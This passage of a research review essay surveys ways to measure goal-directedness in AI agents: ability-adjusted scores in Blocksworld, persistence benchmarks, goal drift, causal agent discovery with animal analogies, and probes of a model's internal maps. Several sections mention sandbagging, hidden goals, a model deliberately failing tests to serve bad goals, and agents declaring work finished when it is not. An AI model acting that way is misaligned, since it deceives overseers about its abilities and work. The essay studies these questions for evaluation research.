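The agent did a quarter of the measuring it was capable of and still scored 0.89, because GD depends on how much the skipped measurements lower the tower, which here is little more than a millimetre on average.

### Estimating ability from the parts of a task

Everitt and colleagues estimate the best a language model could have done on a task, since this cannot be looked up. They split the task into parts, test the model on each one, and simulate an agent that does the whole task, performing each part as well as the model did on that part alone.

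They do this in Blocksworld, a text environment in which a model moves imaginary blocks by writing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The instructions say that measurements are noisy and that repeating them helps. In the task called Information Gathering, the model builds the tallest two-block tower it can. In a separate Height Estimation task, it measures one block as often as it likes and states the height, and the researchers record its errors. They then repeat these steps 10,000 times:

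1. Take the true block heights, and the height of the tower the model built, from one of its real runs.
2. For each block, draw one of the model's recorded errors at random and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower they would make.
4. Choose two blocks at random, and note the height of that tower.

The averages from steps 1, 3 and 4 give the actual, best possible and random performance in the formula. The procedure is a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an average by drawing many random samples.

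There are three other main tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. There are 3 ways to do this with three blocks and 15 with five. The separate tests check how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it works out their heights, and whether it picks the best from a list. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to 20% of its own replies. The Combined task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

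In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models from Google, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. Each model did every task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using 3, 4 and 5 blocks. The researchers discarded runs longer than about 100 steps. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's responses.

### What the models left unused

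Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance. All eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then went ahead without doing so and built a worse tower than it could have.

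The results also show that GD differs from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built towers about as well there as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were almost flawless in the building test but did no better than the others in the full task.

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, but this was not the main cause of the gap. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

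The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model and depends only partly on the task. They looked for the same order in a test of whether a model tries again after a setback. The model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. Models with higher GD generally built higher towers, but the Gemini models did not fit this pattern.

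This is modest evidence for a stable trait. Three of the eight models were Gemini models, and the four main tasks share an environment and several subtasks, so a model that measures carelessly will lose points on both tasks that involve measuring. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

They also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's effort by adding a line to its instructions. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five models of about the same age. Describing a task as futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and quality, while encouragement, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. It's hard to tell whether discouragement lowers anything like motivation,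 because a model that reads "there is no point in trying hard" may just be following an instruction to do less.

### Where the estimate of ability can go wrong

GD is accurate only if its estimate of ability is accurate, and that estimate assumes that a model uses its abilities more fully on a small task than on a large one. Suppose the agent in the earlier example had measured only once in the separate test as well. The simulation would then put its best possible average at 17.83 cm, the same as its actual average, and its GD would be 1. An agent that underuses its abilities equally on every task therefore scores as fully goal-directed.

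The Blocksworld results give some reason to worry about this. Everitt and colleagues use the number of measurements in Height Estimation as a second sign of goal-directedness, and it ranks the models in much the same order as GD does. But if willingness affects how long a model keeps measuring, it also affects the errors from which they estimate ability. Less willing models would then seem less able than they are, and their GD would be too high. Nahum and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they asked models to rate their own motivation. The ratings separated into a "want" factor and an "able" factor, but the two correlated at 0.66.

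A GD above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the agent's ability. This could happen if the larger task motivated the model more or gave it more time to notice and fix mistakes. The simulation also leaves out some sensible strategies. In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two that looked tallest four times each and the other two once each, and built the best possible tower. The simulated agent can't concentrate its effort this way, because it draws its errors for every block from the same pool.

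The method also needs a task that splits cleanly into parts and a model that understands how the parts fit together. If the model lacks that understanding, a low score may reflect poor planning. In the logs, models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. In *GDM paper*, a short online review, Thomas Kwa adds that researchers must be able to calculate performance on the whole task from performance on the parts. That is easy for building towers and much harder for a task like writing a grant application.

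Kwa also complains that the test was already too easy. The two best models scored above 95%, which leaves little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. He thinks GD could still help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. This would work only if the model sandbagged on the whole task and not on its parts.

Finally, GD measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, which would give it a reason to stop measuring early. It would then get a low GD for building towers while consistently pursuing another goal. That score is right for someone who wants to know whether the model will do the job it has been given, but it shouldn't reassure someone worried about hidden goals.

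### Persistence in the agents of 2026

The eight models are long out of date. Newer agents work on much longer tasks, and recent benchmarks record when the agents stop and how much they leave undone. These benchmarks don't calculate GD, but some are relevant to the same distinction between ability and willingness.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps each piece of work easy so that an agent is unlikely to fail for lack of skill. In one set of tasks, the agent must find a set number of items in a software project, and a separate program checks each one. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks with a target of 50 items, but succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition when the target was 100.

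Some of the other experiments suggest that this apparent giving up may come from poor record-keeping. Cai and colleagues tried software that refused to let an agent finish before it had enough items. Agents were still unreliable on large targets because they kept submitting items they had already found. Software that also kept track of submitted items and visited search pages raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 30.6% to 69.4% in one set-up. So even when each step is easy, an agent may fall short because it has lost track of what it has done.

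The clearest cases of unused capacity come from Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*. They built 1,050 office and industrial tasks, such as booking travel or updating linked documents, and gave them to five current models. They measured a task's size by the amount of text that a successful run exchanges with its tools, which ranged from 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to a million. On average, the models met 90.4% of the individual goals in the smallest tasks and 46.8% in the largest. Each agent could make a limited number of tool calls. Among failed runs that the agent itself ended, the share in which it had met under a quarter of the goals and left over half of its tool calls unused rose from 2.4% in the smallest tasks to 54.0% in the largest.

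In one of these runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete 81 pages. It finished 11, using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls, and submitted its work. When prompted to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work. By contrast, Grok 4.6 made 3,571 tool calls in a large logistics task, recovered from 170 errors and completed all 256 bookings.

This difference between the two models may reflect the software they ran in as well as their character. Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks inside Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. It completed 42 of them, compared with 9 in the main set-up. The change of software altered several things, including how the model called its tools and how it condensed its earlier work, so it is unclear which one mattered. But a model whose success rate rises from 18% to 84% when the surrounding software changes is unlikely to have a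 fixed level of persistence, so if GD measures a trait, it is a trait of the model and its software together.

Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol met the smallest share of goals of any model overall, but the largest share in the biggest finance tasks. These figures measure performance, so differences in ability could explain them, but they still weaken the case for extrapolating from a few block-stacking tasks to a model's behaviour in general.

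Agents also stop early because they don't know what else to do, or think they have finished. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, counted 1,053 incomplete runs. In 71% of them, the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Agents failed to finish mainly because they did not find a way to reach the outcome. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, attributes many early exits to weak self-checking. Agents are getting better at these long tasks. The best of 17 models passed 28.3% of them in July 2026, and GPT-6-astra passed 48.1% of a revised and larger set in October.

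More persistence isn't always better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with different horizon lengths. On a simple text-editing task, an agent trained at a horizon of 8K succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds, while one trained at 16K succeeded in three and averaged 23. On another simple task, the 16K agent often produced a working program, noticed a trivial formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. The 16K agent would score as more goal-directed on a count of steps, like the count of measurements in Height Estimation, but not on GD, which is based on the result.

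Users can now also set the reasoning effort of many models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares the settings that developers offer. Encouragement in the prompt was a crude substitute for such a setting. Anyone reporting a GD score for a current model would have to state the setting used.

### Losing the goal and making scattered errors

An agent can work hard throughout a task and end up pursuing the wrong thing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, call this goal drift and test it with a simulated investment fund. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent's instructions tell it to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead. Drift at step $t$ depends on how much money is in stocks that serve each aim:

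$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{money serving the set goal} - \text{money serving the rival goal}}{\text{total budget}}$$

The score is 0 if all the money goes toward the assigned goal and 1 if all of it goes toward the rival goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted toward the rival goal, while the newer models stayed at or very near 0.

Their resistance was fragile. In one test, newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, and they could still see GPT-4o mini's messages. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a related experiment, several models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues found that this was partly due to unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt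 explicitly required the whole budget, including existing holdings, to serve the goal.

Drift has different causes that a single score can't separate. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose goal has dropped out of its working text from one that still has the goal but no longer connects it to the objects it concerns. Neither agent is unwilling to pursue its goal. Trained values can also pull an agent away from its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) identifies them as a likely factor in drift, along with outside pressure and the build-up of earlier text.

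Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, is confounded by ability, as are the scores that GD was meant to improve on. Hägele and colleagues found that it rises with longer reasoning even among repeated attempts at a single question, so the rise isn't explained only by harder questions taking longer. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but less consistent in their errors. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that searches for the minimum of a function. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggested to them that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently.

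The blogger RobertM objects, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that a small model in that experiment misses the target because it lacks skill, so its bias is no sign of a wrong goal. He also points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. In reply, one of the researchers accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing name. They had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, not how many errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other.

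## Goal-directedness as adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that has found the best price for its product meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve can, but it isn't an agent. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay as it is and the water would flow past.

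The definition is partly a correction to *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system actually does. The stronger objection concerns a system that makes a single choice between two options. Any description of its behaviour is very short, so attributing a goal to it can't make the description shorter, but the system can still change its choice when the consequences change. The rock is a weaker example, because "stays where it is" already describes it so briefly that an observer would have little reason to add a goal.

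### The mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' version of the mouse example, the mouse starts in the middle of three squares and has to move before it knows where the cheese is. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$.

The model has two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens in one run: the mouse's move $D$, its final position $X$, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Each object-level variable has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, that determines how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. $\tilde{X}$ is the slipperiness of the ice, $\tilde{U}$ is the cheese's usual place, and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's rule for choosing a move.

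If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. The best move depends on both $p$ and $q$:

| Move takes effect ($p$) | Cheese on the right ($q$) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

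In the first row, a mouse that goes right out of habit does as well as a mouse that wants the cheese, and both get the same maximum entropy goal-directedness score. In the second row, the ice usually carries a mouse the opposite way. The habitual mouse still goes right and now succeeds 30% of the time, while the other mouse learns to go left. To tell the mice apart, an experimenter has to change one mechanism at a time. If she changed the ice and the cheese together, she would move from the first row to the last, where both mice still go right.

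The mouse also needs a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it on the grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier runs. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice in every run and waits until the mouse's behaviour settles. If she pushes the mouse to the left in one run, she intervenes on an object-level variable, and the mouse can't adapt.

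### From interventions to a diagram

The first algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds out which variables directly affect which. It takes two variables, $W$ and $V$, and holds all the others at fixed values $r$. It draws an arrow from $W$ to $V$ if changing $W$ ever makes a difference to $V$:

$$P(V \mid do(W = w, \text{rest} = r)) \neq P(V \mid do(W = w', \text{rest} = r))$$

Here $do$ means the experimenter sets the values. For the mouse, the algorithm draws the ordinary arrows from move to position and from position to cheese. It also draws arrows from $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$, because the mouse's rule changes with the ice and the usual place of the cheese.

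These arrows don't yet distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. For that, the algorithm cuts some of the links and repeats the experiments:

1. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to hand it over. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means.
2. She reconnects the cheese and makes the moves useless by carrying the mouse to a random side whichever way it goes. The mouse stops adapting to the cheese's usual place, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its moves achieved.

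An arrow between mechanisms is *terminal* if it remains when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects any other variable, and disappears when the second mechanism's variable no longer does. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ meets both conditions, the first because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model. The second condition excludes changes in behaviour that serve no purpose. For example, a colder floor might make the mouse veer left, but it would do so even if its moves had no effect.

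A second algorithm turns the result into a causal influence diagram. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. It labels all other variables chance events. In the mouse example, the move is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance event. Kenton and colleagues obtain these labels from experiments, while MacDermott and colleagues start with them as a hypothesis and score how well it predicts behaviour.

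They prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. The two most demanding are that agents respond optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Another assumption rules out some ordinary cases of cooperation. If a human and a robot have the same utility, the method treats them as a single agent.

Kenton and colleagues apply the method on paper to a recommender system that was meant to be safe. The system chooses the content that a model of the user's original opinions predicts will get the most clicks, and an earlier analysis concluded that it had no incentive to change those opinions. But developers often fit such a model to records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would change, and so would the predictions and the system's policy. By the causal definition,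 the system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which the original diagram did not show.

### Rats, pigeons and food

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on animals decades earlier. Dickinson's first criterion is that a rat should press a lever less once its food has become unappealing, and the test for this is called *outcome devaluation*. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes the classic method, in which the food is paired with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. The rat then gets the lever back, but no food arrives during the test, so it cannot learn anything new from pressing.

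The result depends on the rat's history. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on learning, rats tend to press less after moderate training and to keep pressing after extensive training or disruption of the prefrontal cortex. Two rats could therefore press the same lever equally often, one for the food and the other from habit, and an observer could not tell them apart until the food changed.

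The other main test keeps the food the same and changes what the lever does, so that pressing it no longer produces food or even prevents food from arriving. In the mouse example, devaluation changes $\tilde{U}$ and this test changes $\tilde{X}$. A rat could pass the devaluation test without working through the consequences of each action, by storing a prediction of where its usual behaviour leads and combining it with what that outcome is now worth. Changing the lever's effect can expose this, because the stored prediction would then be wrong.

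Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal's approach to food is not enough to show that it acts on a belief and a desire. Their evidence came from omission schedules, in which approaching the food makes the animal lose it. Chicks kept approaching a food bowl under such a schedule. Critics replied that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) with the record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. Once pecking cancelled the food, the signal stopped attracting the pigeon, and it stopped pecking. The food then came back and the pigeon started pecking again, a cycle it went through twice in 40 trials.

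If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, after getting food by not pecking, it started pecking again. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that watching an animal in its natural surroundings can't show whether it acts on such beliefs, because evolution will have made even thoughtless behaviour look sensible there. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the behaviour leads to.

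A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that pressed for sugar solution and did not change their behaviour when they were thirsty instead of hungry. Rats that had previously had both the solution and food pellets while thirsty did change their behaviour. Without that experience, the rats apparently did not know what the solution was worth to them when they were thirsty.

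People too can seem to act out of habit when they don't know what their actions do. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless. The patients also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome. Extensive training does not reliably create habits in people either, since five attempts to do so in healthy volunteers failed.

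### Whose adaptation counts

Suppose engineers reverse a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already installed will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by the causal definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Its policy is usually fixed after training and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They think that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them, and that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include that process.

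Heyes and Dickinson take a narrower view, counting only the rationality of the individual animal's own psychological processes as evidence of beliefs and desires, and excluding evolution's contribution. The *Portia* spiders' rule about horizontal lines illustrates the difference between the two positions. If the rule had failed to lead spiders to prey, evolution would probably have produced another one. The spider together with its evolution therefore adapts, though an individual spider following the rule might not.

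Both questions are worth asking, but an answer to one is not an answer to the other. The process that trained the coin agent rewarded getting the coin, and it would probably have produced different behaviour if the coins had been in other places, so the process was aimed at the coin. The finished agent, however, went to the coin's old spot, so anyone who attributed that goal to it would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. It would also be misleading to say that a finished network is not an agent at all, because this one was still good at finding its way.

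The boundary is harder to draw for language models. Their weights normally stay fixed while people use them, but they can respond to new information in their input. Suppose a coding agent reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stops using it. If its policy is a rule that maps everything it reads to an action, the agent has applied the same rule to a different input. But if a researcher treats the notice as a change in the command's mechanism, the agent has adapted its policy and passes the test.

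The causal definition doesn't determine which description of a system to use. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism labels, and the method finds an agent only in the labelled version. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the same score for both versions.

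### Devaluation for learning machines

AI researchers have borrowed the devaluation design to test systems that are still learning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) uses environments with two end points. At first, the system gets a reward of 4 at one end point and 2 at the other, and it can learn from every part of the environment. The researchers then cut the larger reward to 1 and train the system only in a small zone around that end point, which it can't leave without ending the run. The system can learn that this end point is now worth less, but it gets no new experience elsewhere. The researchers test whether it now heads for the other end point from the rest of the environment.

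On a small grid, a system called Sarsa(λ), which learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict their results, kept heading for the devalued end point, like an overtrained rat. The researchers also tested three simple systems that learned to predict results and used the predictions to plan. All three had learned the original task about equally well, but only one changed its route everywhere. Another updated its estimates only for the square it was on. The third predicted two steps ahead but based its predictions on its old behaviour. These last two mostly moved back and forth and got no reward, while Sarsa(λ) still collected its reward of 1. A test that only compared rewards would have ranked Sarsa(λ), the most habitual system, above two of the planners.

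Larger systems of the time also did badly. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from images to predict what will happen, adapted poorly when they controlled a simulated arm with two targets. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), Harm van Seijen and colleagues had earlier tested DeepMind's MuZero on a simple driving task. It adapted much better than Sarsa(λ) but still fell well short of the ideal. These experiments changed only the rewards. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) introduced a harder version of the test in which the effects of actions can change too.

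This test is stricter than the causal definition. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn from as many runs as it needs, and most reinforcement learning systems eventually adapt if they can explore the whole changed environment, so nearly all of them would count as agents while they are learning. Wan and colleagues test whether a system can infer from a little local evidence that it should behave differently elsewhere, which is closer to what the rat has to do.

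Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation experiment for language-model agents but haven't run it. They would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards, one briefly and one at length, then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. A language model's pretraining data probably includes textbook descriptions of habits, and the model might imitate them. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore add a third copy that receives the training history in words instead of being trained. If this copy also kept working for the worthless outcome, the experiment would not show that training had formed a habit.

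### The price of intervening

The causal approach can separate systems that behave identically until something changes, such as the two mice on ice, but it needs a great deal of control over the system's surroundings. For each pair of variables, the algorithm may have to test every combination of the other variables' settings, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most useful where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. For the recommender system, an experimenter would have to change how people's opinions respond to what they read, which would be hard to do outside a simulation. MacDermott and colleagues regard the algorithm as theoretical and see practicality as an advantage of their own measure.

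The system also has to notice each change and be able to respond to it. A mouse that wants cheese but never learns that the ice has changed will look like the habitual mouse, just as the thirsty rats seemed not to care what they were pressing for. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also depend on which variables the researcher has included.

Even a perfect experiment gives only a yes-or-no answer. Any difference in the mouse's behaviour is enough to draw an arrow, so a mouse that goes right 80% of the time on normal ice and 79% on reversed ice could count as an agent just as much as one that switches completely. MacDermott and colleagues think treating agency as a matter of degree fits Dennett's view better.

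## Looking for goals inside the system

The mouse that wants cheese and the mouse that goes right out of habit behave alike until somebody changes the ice, but their brains presumably differ all along. A researcher who could find that difference could tell which mouse she had without changing its environment. She has a better chance of finding it in a neural network than in an animal, because she can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the network from exactly the same starting point.

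Internal evidence could also help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. An agent that fails may have no goal, or it may have the right goal but a mistaken belief about where it is. An agent may also succeed for a reason that won't last, as the coin agent did while the coin stayed in its usual place. If researchers had found that its network responded to the place and not to the coin, they could have predicted the failure before anyone moved the coin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises a harder case, in which a system with bad goals behaves well, or deliberately fails a test, because doing so serves those goals. More tests of the same sort would not expose the system's goals, because it would keep behaving well.

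To get any of these benefits, a researcher needs a way to tell which of a network's numbers represent a goal. Some methods only read the numbers, while others also change them and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

### Policies that suit many rewards

The method in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* starts from behaviour. Any policy is optimal for some reward function, as the circling mouse showed, so Xu and Rivera ask how many reward functions a policy is optimal for. They take a Markov decision process with no rewards in it and generate policies in three ways:

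- They pick an action at random for every state.
- They give every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, and find an optimal policy for those rewards.
- They put random rewards on a few transitions, with roughly zero everywhere else, and find an optimal policy for those. This is a *sparse* reward function.

The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these procedures, for example

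$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

With ten states and four actions in each, there are $4^{10}$ deterministic policies, about a million, all equally likely under random choice. A policy that random rewards produce once in 10,000 draws would therefore score about 105. Using sparse rewards in the numerator favours policies that suit simple goals, since rewards for three transitions take less information to specify than rewards for all of them. This counts against convoluted goals, such as the one that rewards exactly the mouse's circles.

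Nobody can compute these probabilities for a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two procedures. If the classifier assigns a probability $p$ that a policy came from the more goal-directed procedure, Bayes' rule gives $G = p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 means a score of 9.

They tried this on 10,000 small random MDPs in which every state had an action that led back to itself. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Optimal policies did so less often and passed through states with more exits, perhaps because reaching the best rewards requires moving through other states first. However, the same features could not distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In less regular MDPs, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible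 policies, so the ratio would hardly help to distinguish policies there.

Another classifier, a graph neural network, did separate sparse from dense in a simulated taxi game. But when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a trained taxi's 500 responses so that it got stuck in loops, the classifier rated it about as goal-directed as before. They suspect the classifier was mostly detecting how often a policy stays in one state.

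All of these classifiers took policies as input, which are complete descriptions of an agent's behaviour. Xu and Rivera base their definition on the intentional stance and describe it as agnostic about an agent's internal structure. Their only experiment that uses internal states is the one on a language model, whose policy nobody could write out as a table.

### What sparse training leaves behind

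For that experiment they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, using either dense training, which corrected the model on every token of the text, or sparse training, which corrected it on one token chosen at random. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of model by their activations. On models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier still rated the one-token models as the most sparse and the dense models as the least, with models trained on ten tokens in between. They also tested it on a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method that updates a model once per text instead of once per token. The classifier labelled this model sparse about 66% of the time.

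The classifier clearly found something that carries over between datasets, but it's doubtful that it found goal-directedness. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on token $i$ of a text with $N$ tokens. If training picks the token at random, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i,$$

which is the dense loss. Both kinds of training therefore push the model towards the same predictions, and the sparse kind just does it with noisier updates. The classifier may have detected the noise, or how much each model had learned.

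Sparse rewards in an MDP are different, because they can lie many steps away and a policy has to look ahead to reach them. But sparsity is a property of the training, not of the policy it produces. A mouse rewarded for every step towards the cheese could learn the same route as one rewarded only on arrival. Xu and Rivera acknowledge much of this. They warn that the classifier may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process, and that they can't check what it measures without an agreed example of a goal-directed network. If they assumed that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed systems, they would be assuming what they set out to test.

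### Judging an agent by its own map

A better use of internals is to find out how an agent represents its situation. The hungry mouse with a blocked nose fails to reach the cheese, but if a researcher could read from its brain where it expects the cheese to be, she could check whether it heads there. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness accounts for an agent's limits by testing its abilities separately. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, Arghal and colleagues try to read those limits from the agent's activations instead.

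The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It sees the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chooses one move at a time after brief reasoning. The grids are 7 to 15 squares on a side and range from open floors to mazes. The agent made fewer optimal moves on larger and more cluttered grids. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent's performance seems to depend on the difficulty of the task rather than on incidental details of the layout.

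When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, now useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In these grids, 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of its mistakes took it towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so a test that counted only arrivals would not have shown the key's effect. In another set of grids, with two equally short routes, the agent collected a useless key that lay on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games.

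They then looked for a representation of the grid inside the agent using *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal states. The probe received the coordinates of one square and the activations from the last tokens of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. It predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map. A nonlinear probe got around 70% of squares right. On 11-by-11 grids it got 75.7% right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

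The researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. Their comparison can't establish that, because of how they fed in the coordinates. For activations $h$ and a square $(x, y)$, a linear probe gives each label $c$ the score

$$w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c.$$

Within one grid, $h$ is fixed, so it raises or lowers a label's score by the same amount on every square. Such a probe could not pick out a goal in the middle of the grid even if the activations contained the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible form.

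The nonlinear maps usually marked the right squares for the agent and the goal, but they also marked several neighbouring squares, and they showed walls poorly. The single best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues next worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the agent's failures come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

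That reading is plausible, but some of the same results count against it. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than the decoded map, which was supposed to represent its beliefs. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid (86.6% of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest). The researchers point out that choosing a single location for the agent and the goal discards the map's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate locations, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, so the figure would have risen somewhat even if the map were unrelated to the agent's beliefs. The 57.9% also needs a baseline, because some careless moves will be right on a blurry map by chance.

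The activations also contained some information about upcoming moves. A decoder that had to predict up to ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. But it predicted the first five moves together better from the earlier activations, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing among four directions would do this about 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that had learned only that paths tend to run straight would also beat that rate. The accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, which fits the researchers' suggestion that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the layout to the next step.

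### When decoded information does nothing

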